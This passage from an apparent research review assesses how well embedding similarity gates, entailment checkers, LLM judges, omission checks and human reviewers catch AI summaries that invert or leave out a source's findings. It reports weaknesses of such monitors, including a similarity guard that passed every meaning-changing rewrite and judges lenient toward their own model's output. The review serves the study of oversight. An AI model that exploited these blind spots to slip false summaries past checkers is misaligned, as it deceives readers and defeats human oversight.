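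### Tests on reversed sentences

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used software to convert a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, make one change to the graph, and turn the graph back into text. They then measured how often each of 29 embedding models scored the altered sentence as at least as close to the original as a real paraphrase was.

| Change | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
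|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

The two changes most likely to produce an inversion misled the models most often. The best model, sentence-t5-large, did well on all five.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found a similar rate with ten models and a different set of sentences. Given a close paraphrase and a simple negation of a sentence, eight newer models placed the negation closer to the original 23% of the time on average, and two older ones 27%. In one example covering nine models, eight placed the negation of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to it than the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth scored them equally.

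Monitoring is harder than the task these models were given, because a monitor has to judge a single output against a fixed threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. The lowest similarity among them was 0.83, and a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, so it never raised an alarm. A better threshold would barely have helped, since even one chosen using the test answers gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful rewrites passed) of at most 0.58, where chance is 0.5.

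Frias also argues that tests like these can make embeddings look worse than they are. A reversal usually changes one word and a paraphrase changes many, so a score that tracks wording will usually rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording with the original, the two best of nine setups ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time, so these embeddings did contain information about the reversal. But real summaries aren't matched for wording, and the test had only ten sentence pairs in each category.

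Length makes a reversal harder to detect here too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain university grants. A negated version scored 0.98 for similarity to the original, higher than the 0.96 for a version that said "may very well be available." For the summaries of company reports, Zmandar and colleagues found that BERTScore rated the original above a version with altered words only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the kind of alteration. The word-pair version of ROUGE did so at least 95% of the time, but it would also have lowered the score of a harmless rewording.

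### Training on negation

Developers can train embedding models to separate opposites. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained MPNet this way on nearly 69,000 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases. They then measured how far the similarity score fell when a translation was altered in various ways. On this scale, replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence gives about 1.

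| Change to the translation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Neighboring words swapped | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The gain extended partly to antonyms, although most of the training examples used simple negation. It did not extend to names, numbers or word order. The test did not cover swapped roles, such as the drug and the placebo changing places, but the result for word order suggests that the gain may not extend to them either.

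Truong and colleagues used more varied examples. They had GPT-3.5 negate each sentence in four ways, for instance with "no" or an opposite verb, and write two hedged versions with phrases such as "it is unclear if". Training then pushed the negated versions away from the original and pulled the hedged ones closer. Afterward, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

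The models were tested on NevIR, a search benchmark. Each item has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one suited to each query. A model gets credit for an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always ranks them in the same order for both queries scores zero.

| Model | NevIR | General search benchmark |
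|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.1% | 43.1 |
| Version by Anschütz and colleagues | 18.1% | 36.1 |
| Version by Truong and colleagues | 40.6% | 35.8 |

The original MPNet scored far below chance because it was largely insensitive to the negation. The newest version did five times as well but still failed on most items, and both trained versions became worse at ordinary search. That decline matters less for a company that uses separate models for search and monitoring.

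Retraining may not be necessary. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match text with images and found that adding "not" shifted the text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding therefore contained information about the negation, but the similarity score reflected it poorly. Cao's method applies the same idea to text. It leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations.

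This raised the eight newer models' average accuracy on simple negation from 77% to 82%. Cao then tried a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, where a model must pick the one true paraphrase out of three. The weights learned from simple negation added only about 2 points to an average of 59%, while weights learned from 200 examples of the harder test added about 15. So most of the improvement depended on training with the same kind of change.

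Frias tested a simpler repair, a guard that used word overlap as well as embedding similarity, and it failed for a related reason. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of instructions but only 0.53 on a set from a separate writing session. Frias did not test models trained on negation. Neither Cao nor Anschütz and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues tested whether an improved model detects one reversed claim in a long document. A monitor could split the summary into sentences and compare each with the closest sentence in the source. This would avoid some of the dilution, but the model would still have to detect the reversed sentence.

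### Unfaithful answers in general

Similarity scores also miss errors other than inversions. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that combined embedding similarity with word-by-word matching and an entailment score. Sinha set its threshold to catch about 95% of the unfaithful outputs in each dataset and counted the false alarms.

| Unfaithful outputs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
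| Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| GPT-3's errors in biographies | 50% |
| Errors by six models in answers, summaries and data descriptions | 88% |
| False answers ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval | 100% |

The detector worked perfectly on answers that belonged to a different question but was nearly useless on most of the errors models made themselves. For summaries alone, the false-alarm rate was 90%.

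The HaluEval result conflicts with Marín's report that cosine similarity alone, with a different embedding model, separated HaluEval's false answers from its correct ones with an AUROC of 0.94. The choice of model and the way each study computed similarity may explain the gap. Since ChatGPT was instructed to write those false answers, the 88% figure is a better guide to ordinary errors. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) also found that similarity measures performed poorly. On 5,000 answers, it reports AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.42 for three embedding measures and a word-overlap score, which is worse than chance.

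### What similarity scores are good for

Similarity scores are good at detecting text on the wrong subject. If a software fault attached a summary of an earnings report to a drug trial, a similarity check would probably catch it. This fits Sinha's result for swapped answers and the large drop that Anschütz and colleagues found for unrelated sentences.

The check becomes less useful as the wrong text gets closer to the right subject. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared models' descriptions of researchers with correct ones. Average similarity was 0.88 for descriptions that showed the model knew the person and 0.80 for the others, but the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist can resemble the correct one because both describe a computer scientist.

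Embedding models can sort and compare texts by subject nearly as well as much larger systems. Across 37 tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), including classification, clustering and search, the best embedding model averaged 77.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.6.

Embeddings can also find the part of a long source relevant to a claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) found that negation gets lost in this kind of search through biomedical papers, because supporting and contradicting passages are about the same topic. This can help a monitor, because a search for "the drug did reduce deaths" is likely to return "the drug did not reduce deaths", which is the evidence a checker needs to compare the claim with its source.

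## How well do checkers that read the source work?

Checkers that read the source can catch inversions that an output-only monitor must miss, but they still make many mistakes. On the main human-labeled benchmark, two of the strongest systems miss about a fifth of unsupported claims and wrongly reject about a fifth of supported ones. Checking a summary claim by claim also can't show what the summary left out. If inversions are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good checker.

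### From summary to verdict

A standard checker splits the summary into single claims, finds the relevant passages in the source, judges each claim against those passages, and combines the verdicts. For example, a source might read "The trial enrolled 1,200 patients. The drug lowered blood pressure. It did not reduce deaths." A model summarizes this as "In a trial of 1,200 patients, the drug lowered blood pressure and reduced deaths, with few side effects."

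| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 1,200 patients | "The trial enrolled 1,200 patients" | Entailed |
| The drug lowered blood pressure | "The drug lowered blood pressure" | Entailed |
| The drug reduced deaths | "It did not reduce deaths" | Contradicted |
| The drug had few side effects | None | Unsupported |

A claim is contradicted if it must be false whenever the source is true. It is unsupported if the source leaves open whether it is true or false.

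Any of these steps can go wrong. Splitting may drop a qualifier, turning "reduced deaths in patients over 70" into "reduced deaths". The search may return "It did not reduce deaths" without the sentence that explains what "it" is, which is why many checkers also fetch the neighboring sentences.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a version of this procedure that treats each sentence as one claim. For each summary sentence $s_j$, software finds the $K$ most similar source sentences and adds their neighbors to form passages $d_{j,1}, \dots, d_{j,K}$. If $M(s,d)$ is the checker's score for sentence $s$ against passage $d$, then a summary of $m$ sentences gets

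$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k} M(s_j, d_{j,k}), \qquad \text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{score}(s_j)$$

Using only the highest-scoring passage makes sense because one supporting passage is usually enough, but it can miss an inversion. If the trial report's introduction mentions an earlier trial in which the drug did reduce deaths, the claim might score 0.9 against that passage and 0.02 against the new result, and the formula would keep the 0.9.

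### One wrong claim among many

Averaging over claims can also hide an inversion. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, nine of them score 1, and the inverted main finding scores 0. The average is 0.9, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. With 20 claims it would be 0.95, because a single error lowers the average less in a longer summary. A checker that uses the lowest score would flag both summaries, since that score is 0 in each.

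That rule has a cost, because a single false alarm on any claim now condemns the whole summary. If the checker wrongly flags each supported claim with probability $f$, independently of the others, it flags a faithful summary of $n$ claims with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At $f = 2\%$ and $n = 10$, that is 18%. A system could apply the strict rule only to the most important claims, such as a trial's main result, but it would first have to identify them.

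### Three kinds of checker

An *entailment model* is a classifier, trained on pairs of texts, that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. SummaC, an early example, compares the sentences of a summary with those of its source. MiniCheck, a small model from 2024 trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims, matched GPT-4 on this task.

A *question-answering check*, such as QAGS or QAFactEval, turns the summary into questions, answers them from the source, and compares those answers with the summary's. For the drug trial, one question might be "Did the drug reduce deaths?" The answer is yes according to the summary and no according to the source, which exposes the inversion. But the check can miss the inversion if the question is "What did the drug reduce?" and the answering model overlooks the source's "not", because both answers may then include "deaths".

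The third option, known as *LLM as a judge*, is to give a general language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports the summary. In 2026 several companies released a cheaper variant, the *decision model*, which picks from a fixed list of verdicts and gives a probability for each instead of writing text.

### Accuracy on human-labeled tests

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people labeled whether a document supports a claim. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of the original, at 77.4%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the scores as of November 2026:

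| Checker | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained entailment model | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |
| Unnamed frontier model | General language model | 79.6%, on a sample of 2,992 claims |

The differences among the last three are too small to matter. The six previously published systems with the highest averages are all decision models. None of the six uses question-answering checks, which Hobbs and Hinson count among the earlier methods.

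GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, asks models from different providers about each part of a claim. Averaged over the datasets, it catches 77.2% of unsupported claims and passes 81.9% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy ranges from 60% on answers to experts' questions to 91% on steps in chains of reasoning.

One of the 11 datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, which is similar to the problem of a single inverted claim in a mostly correct text. Of its 558 summaries, 57 are unsupported. One decision model that judged each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57. GauntletScore caught 33 and missed 24, while passing 95% of the supported summaries. It was right about 15 summaries that the decision model got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. The errors it caught included swapped sides and wrong quantities.

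Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the human labels. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence of texts that people had labeled only as a whole. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average sentence verdict more closely than the lowest one for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. In the part of LLM-AggreFact that excludes the news summaries above, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the multi-sentence texts labeled faithful. A person then reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and agreed that 22 were unfaithful. People apparently often accept a text that is mostly right, so a checker that correctly flags one inverted sentence in such a text would lose points.

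Equal accuracy can also hide opposite habits. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on 2,675 answers, summaries and data descriptions from RAGTruth, a human-labeled collection. Three of them had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%:

| Model | Unfaithful outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% |
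| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% |

GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, cost about $11 for the whole test and took two seconds per output. Decider cost nine cents and took a third of a second.

Checkers can do much worse on hard cases. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of human-labeled summaries by ten models, reports detector accuracies of only about 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that FaithBench's 75 articles were chosen because existing detectors often disagreed about their summaries. The result is therefore weak evidence of how detectors perform on ordinary summaries, and the detectors tested are now two years old.

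Bad summaries are also rarer in practice than in most benchmarks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, NewSum workshop, 2025) tested GPT-4 on news summaries that three developers of summarization systems had rated from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 to 3 counted as unacceptable, and only 9.6% of the summaries were unacceptable for consistency with the source. GPT-4 caught 71% of these, and 65% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the acceptable summaries.

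A panel of GPT-4, Claude and Llama had an F1 score of 0.72 for inconsistent summaries, slightly better than the 0.69 of its best single member. A panel of three weaker models did no better than its best member. The judging models and the systems that wrote the summaries are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Are contradictions easier to catch?

The evidence is mixed on whether direct contradictions are easier to catch than subtle inventions, and the answer depends on the method. Contradictions might seem easier because the source contains a sentence that refutes them.

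*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) reports RAGTruth results by type of error. An entailment check against the source had an AUROC of only 0.666 on plain contradictions and did best on subtle inventions. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same prompt, reached about 0.73 on the contradictions but was weaker on subtle inventions, because a model often repeats the same invention in every answer.

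In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) found a much larger gap. They trained a small model to recover each hidden word of an output from the source, and flagged words it couldn't recover with confidence. The method caught 75.8% of plainly invented text but only 15.8% of plainly contradictory text. In one case, the source said that a pharmacists' association opposed laws on whether pharmacists may take part in executions, but the output said it had "urged" such laws. The method linked "urged" to the right place in the source but didn't flag it, probably because the surrounding words were so similar. It relies on embedding similarity, so it has the same weakness as the similarity scores described earlier.

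General language models seem better at noticing altered statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges transcripts of medical consultations and notes with one added or altered statement. Across eight judge setups, the probability that the judge scored the flawed note below the correct one ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. None of these studies reports a separate figure for inverted findings.

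### Rewordings that change the score

A checker should give two summaries the same score if they mean the same thing. Mujahid and colleagues tested this with six older checkers, including SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, on summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep it accurate, such as paraphrasing it, simplifying it, or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation ("the drug failed" might become "the drug did not succeed").

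All six checkers' scores changed to some extent. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but it had trouble with equivalent negations, especially in the legal summaries. UniEval, which rates several qualities of a summary, had the same trouble on all three datasets. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased, negated or shortened the legal summaries. This matters for inversions because a checker that reacts to the word "not" rather than to its effect on the meaning could flag a faithful negation and pass a false statement that contains no negation.

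Scores also depended on the amount of context. On the original legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each passage included two sentences on either side instead of none. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first average would fail and the second would pass, although the summaries were the same.

Mujahid and colleagues checked GPT-4o's rewrites only with another entailment model, so some rewrites may have introduced real errors. They also had no human labels for these summaries, so the experiment shows how stable the scores are but not how many false claims the checkers would catch.

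### When the judge resembles the writer

A judge may repeat the writer's mistake, such as overlooking a "not", especially if the same model does both jobs. There is also some evidence that models are too lenient with their own work. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged 33.7% of its own additions to a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) to be strictly faithful, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 14.1% of them. When Qwen wrote the additions, it was more lenient than DeepSeek, which suggests that the gap was not just due to Qwen being a stricter judge. The bias did not appear with another method of producing the additions.

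Other studies found weaker effects or none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favored smaller models from their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third scored those from its own family 2.8 points too low. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for any of the three families it tested. None of these tasks was summarization. Choosing a judge from another provider seems a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the judge's errors will be independent of the model's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favored models that behaved like them.

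Style may also affect judges' ratings. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge sometimes gave top faithfulness scores to interpretations of interviews that people considered weak but that stayed close to the speaker's topic and wording. It also marked down reasonable inferences because the speaker had not stated them outright. A judge that favors closeness to the source's wording could easily pass an inversion that keeps that wording.

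### Reversal by omission

Suppose a summary says that the drug lowered blood pressure but omits that it did not reduce deaths. The summary passes a claim-by-claim check because the source entails its only claim.

A *coverage check* works in the opposite direction, listing the important facts in the source and testing whether the summary contains each one. Here it would detect that the result on deaths is missing. It could also catch an ordinary inversion, because a summary that says the drug reduced deaths doesn't contain the fact that the drug didn't reduce them.

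Simply asking a judge whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each of 293 medical notes. Eight judge setups that had scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content scored 0.50 to 0.63 on these omissions. Adding an instruction to check for completeness made the judges flag more notes, both incomplete and correct. These judges all came from one GPT family and had to answer without reasoning first. With the same prompt, a Gemini judge caught about 20% of the omissions with under 4% false alarms.

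Fox and colleagues then had one model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance, and a judge then checked the note for each fact. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that told the model to follow a similar procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost. Both methods still missed most of these notes. One of the researchers, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the multi-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the multi-step method every time without knowing which verdict was which.

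The results depend heavily on which facts are on the list, since every summary leaves some out. A cruder version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the correct notes. Lin (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, to predict which sentences in a patient's record they would include. It then flags important sentences that are missing from an AI summary, which takes about 18 to 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

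Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test a single fact by changing it in the source. Let $X$ be the original source, $X'$ the altered one, and $\ell(S \mid X)$ the average log probability per token that a model gives to summary $S$ after reading $X$. The method computes

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

If $X'$ says that the drug did reduce deaths, a summary that correctly says it did not should become less probable, so $\Delta$ is large. The probability of a summary that doesn't mention deaths should change little. For an inverted summary, $\Delta$ might be negative, since the altered source supports it, but the researchers tested only omissions. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 when they averaged over several alterations. With one alteration it was 0.71 to 0.78, and it fell to about 0.6 after they subtracted the effect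 of harmless rewording, so much of the signal came from changes in wording.

Some methods need less computation, but they may not carry over to new settings. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) reports satisfactory results on French medical texts for EmbedKDECheck, which looks for anomalies in simple word embeddings. Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted the method to English, and it scored 0.501 on their meeting summaries, which is chance level.

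### Genuine quotations, unsupported claims

Some systems make a model attach a quotation from the source to each claim. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source word for word. This reliably catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a quotation supports the claim. For example, if the source says "The drug did not reduce deaths", a model could claim "The drug did reduce deaths" and quote the words "reduce deaths". Requiring whole sentences would bring back the "not", but the checker would still have to compare the meaning of the sentence with the claim to detect the contradiction.

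*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether quotations that had passed a word-for-word check supported the clinical claims they were cited for. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 79% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 44% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's. By a lenient standard, they supported at least 83% of the claims from every model tested. Another language model made these judgments, so some may be wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's strict rate was lower for long claims, perhaps because they contain more details that need support.

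*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) applied the word-for-word check to 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and confirmed 90% of them. It states that passing the check doesn't prove that a quotation supports the recorded value.

The same problem occurs in court filings, where a lawyer may cite a real case for something the court never held. Under the checking prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the model must therefore confirm that the quoted words appear on the cited page, then decide whether the page supports the specific claim or merely discusses the same subject.

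*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used 1,300 passages, some with false citations, to test models that could search legal databases. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresentations of a case's content. Many of these misrepresentations changed the meaning of the court's holding, so this is one of the closest available tests to one of detecting inversions. But GPT-5's overall recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply that only about 41% of its flags were right.

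### What share of the alarms are right?

Suppose a company produces 10,000 summaries, 100 of which invert their sources. A checker with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

If $\pi$ is the share of summaries that are inverted, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

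$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table below applies this formula to the invented checker and to three models with the error rates reported above. It assumes that 1% of summaries are inverted and that the models would have the same error rates on inversions, which nobody has tested.

| Checker | Inversions caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
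| Invented example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 2,851 | 3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 69 | 317 | 18% |
| GPT-4 on news summaries | 71 | 402 | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol and Decider have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol would raise nearly eight times as many alarms and catch 26 more inversions. Which is better depends on how much harm an inversion could do and how much time people have to review the flags. In GPT-4's original test, where almost 10% of the summaries were bad, 65% of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only 15% would be right if 1% of the summaries were bad.

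The checker in the invented example is still useful. Only 10 of the 9,415 summaries it passes are inverted, so a reader's risk of getting an inverted summary falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. Some of the 495 summaries it wrongly flags as inverted would probably have other faults, such as a wrong number or an invented detail, which are likely to be more common than inversions.

For half of the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If a summary makes ten claims and one rejected claim is enough to flag it, the checker could wrongly reject only about 1 in 1,100 supported claims to reach that rate. GauntletScore wrongly rejects nearly 1 in 5 on LLM-AggreFact, though those claims may be harder than the ones in a typical summary.

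## Do human reviewers catch what the software misses?

Human reviewers catch some errors that software misses, but they also miss many. How well they do depends largely on whether they have the source in front of them. In one test, people who compared AI summaries with the original short stories found 58% to 83% of the known unfaithful summaries, depending on the method. A reviewer who relies on memory may do much worse, because reading a wrong summary can change what the reviewer remembers.

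### Reading only the summary

An editor who reads a summary without its source faces the same limit as an output-only monitor, except for what the editor already knows about the subject. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written briefs that contained planted errors, and could look up individual lines of the companies' financial statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment didn't involve people, but a person would also struggle to spot a plausible wrong figure without the accounts.

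Such errors survived editing in a recent book about AI and truth. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes using AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine the book's language. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Obvious faults, such as dead links, were easy to find, but the published book contained 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never said. The problem came to light five days after publication, when a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a single quotation.

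The case doesn't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many false quotations the editors removed. The editors also challenged some of the citations, so they did more than read the text. A false quotation also doesn't necessarily invert its source, though both kinds of error can read well.

### Comparing the summary with the source

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested people who had the source text. Language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote 96 summaries of 32 short stories by amateur writers. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139.

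The researchers compared three methods. In the first, three freelance annotators judged every sentence of each summary, and the summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. In the third, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three other freelancers responded to each suggestion before judging the summary.

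The researchers then combined the results. They accepted every error the annotators or experts had found, but reviewed the AI-assisted group's flags and removed the mistaken ones. This left 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones.

| Reviewers | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | False alarms, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 0 |
| Experts | 43 | 0 |
| Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

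The two zeros mean little, since the researchers counted everything those groups flagged as a real error. The detection rates are probably too high, because the 60 errors don't include any that all three groups missed.

Agreement among reviewers was a poor guide to accuracy. The first group of annotators agreed almost perfectly about individual sentences but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The experts initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries. Annotators and experts also often noticed different errors. Both groups found 24 of the unfaithful summaries, while the experts alone found another 19 and the annotators alone another 11. Using both groups therefore caught more unfaithful summaries than using either one.

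The errors that every group caught tended to concern a story's main events, while the harder ones often involved small details or subtle changes of meaning. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to catch an inverted main finding, but they can miss those too. In one story, the narrator says of a woman that "her heart was mine" and then kills her and cuts out her heart. A summary described him as dreaming of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the annotators missed the error.

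Errors may also become harder to spot as models improve. When an older model's summary was unfaithful, all three annotators flagged the same sentence in 9 of 15 cases. For the newer models, they did so in only 5 of 20. The samples are small, and even the newer models are now more than two years old.

The experts took about ten hours to compare the summaries with the stories, or roughly six minutes per summary. At 240 words a minute, reading a story and its summary once takes just under four minutes, so the check took longer than reading the story would have. For a long report, a check this thorough would use up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

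People also overlook errors in work they have good reason to read closely. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those substantive. However, scientific reviewers aren't expected to check every line, so this doesn't measure how well they would do if asked to look for errors.

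### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. It probably contributed to the 15 false alarms in the AI-assisted group. In one case, a summary described a character named Hope as a victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested this was wrong, and the annotators agreed because the story says the curse was on her father. But Hope also says it "cursed me to this life", so the summary was right. Subbiah and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had strongly influenced the annotators. The AI-assisted group also judged whole summaries rather than single sentences, which may explain some of the false alarms.

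The mistake reviewers are more likely to make depends on what the software displays. In this test, GPT-4 only pointed out possible errors, so automation bias could only cause false alarms. A system that marks a summary as "verified" might instead lead reviewers to miss an inversion.

People may not notice that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read AI summaries alongside reviews by other users. They said they preferred the reviews, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as their own rankings indicated. The researchers doubt that warnings would help much, since participants were already skeptical of AI. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the participants were not looking for errors.

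### Relying on memory

Some reviewers know the source but don't look at it again. For example, a police officer might check an AI-written report of an incident from the day before, or a manager might approve the minutes of a meeting from memory. (AI drafts don't always save time, either. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which software that drafted police reports from body-camera audio did not change how long the reports took.)

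Sim, Eiger and Kohno studied how a wrong summary affects such a person's memory in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They used two 25-second animations in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference was the road sign, which was a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize two short video clips five times. Although the prompt asked for at least 300 factual words, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added something that was not in the clip. In one, the pedestrian did not enter the road, although the pedestrian does in the clip. Two clips are too few to give a general error rate, and interpreting a video is a different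 task from summarizing text.

The second part was an experiment with adults in the United States. Participants watched one of the clips and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary adapted from ChatGPT's. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong sign. Participants then answered 12 two-option questions about the clip. Among the 328 people in the analysis, those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one.

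The researchers assigned the summaries at random, so the gap implies that the summary determined the answer for at least roughly 39% of participants. Some of these people may have remembered the right sign until the summary changed their minds, while others may never have noticed the sign and believed what they read. Neither kind of reviewer would catch the error.

Participants remembered the rest of the clip well, answering the other 11 questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, according to Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. Knowing that the text came from an AI did not keep them from being misled. Among those who read a misleading summary, 46.3% chose the right sign when told that an AI had written it, and 43.4% when told that a professional transcriber had, a difference that could easily be due to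 chance. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

The experiment tested participants' memory and didn't ask them to look for mistakes, so the results don't show how many would have noticed the wrong sign if they had been trying to. The wrong sign was also planted, not an error the models had made on their own.

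The timing is realistic for a reviewer, though. SmarterArticles recounts 1978 experiments on this *misinformation effect*, in which Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found that misleading information distorted people's memories more when it came just before a memory test than when it came straight after the event. A reviewer who reads the summary and then immediately decides whether it is right also sees any misleading information just before the test.

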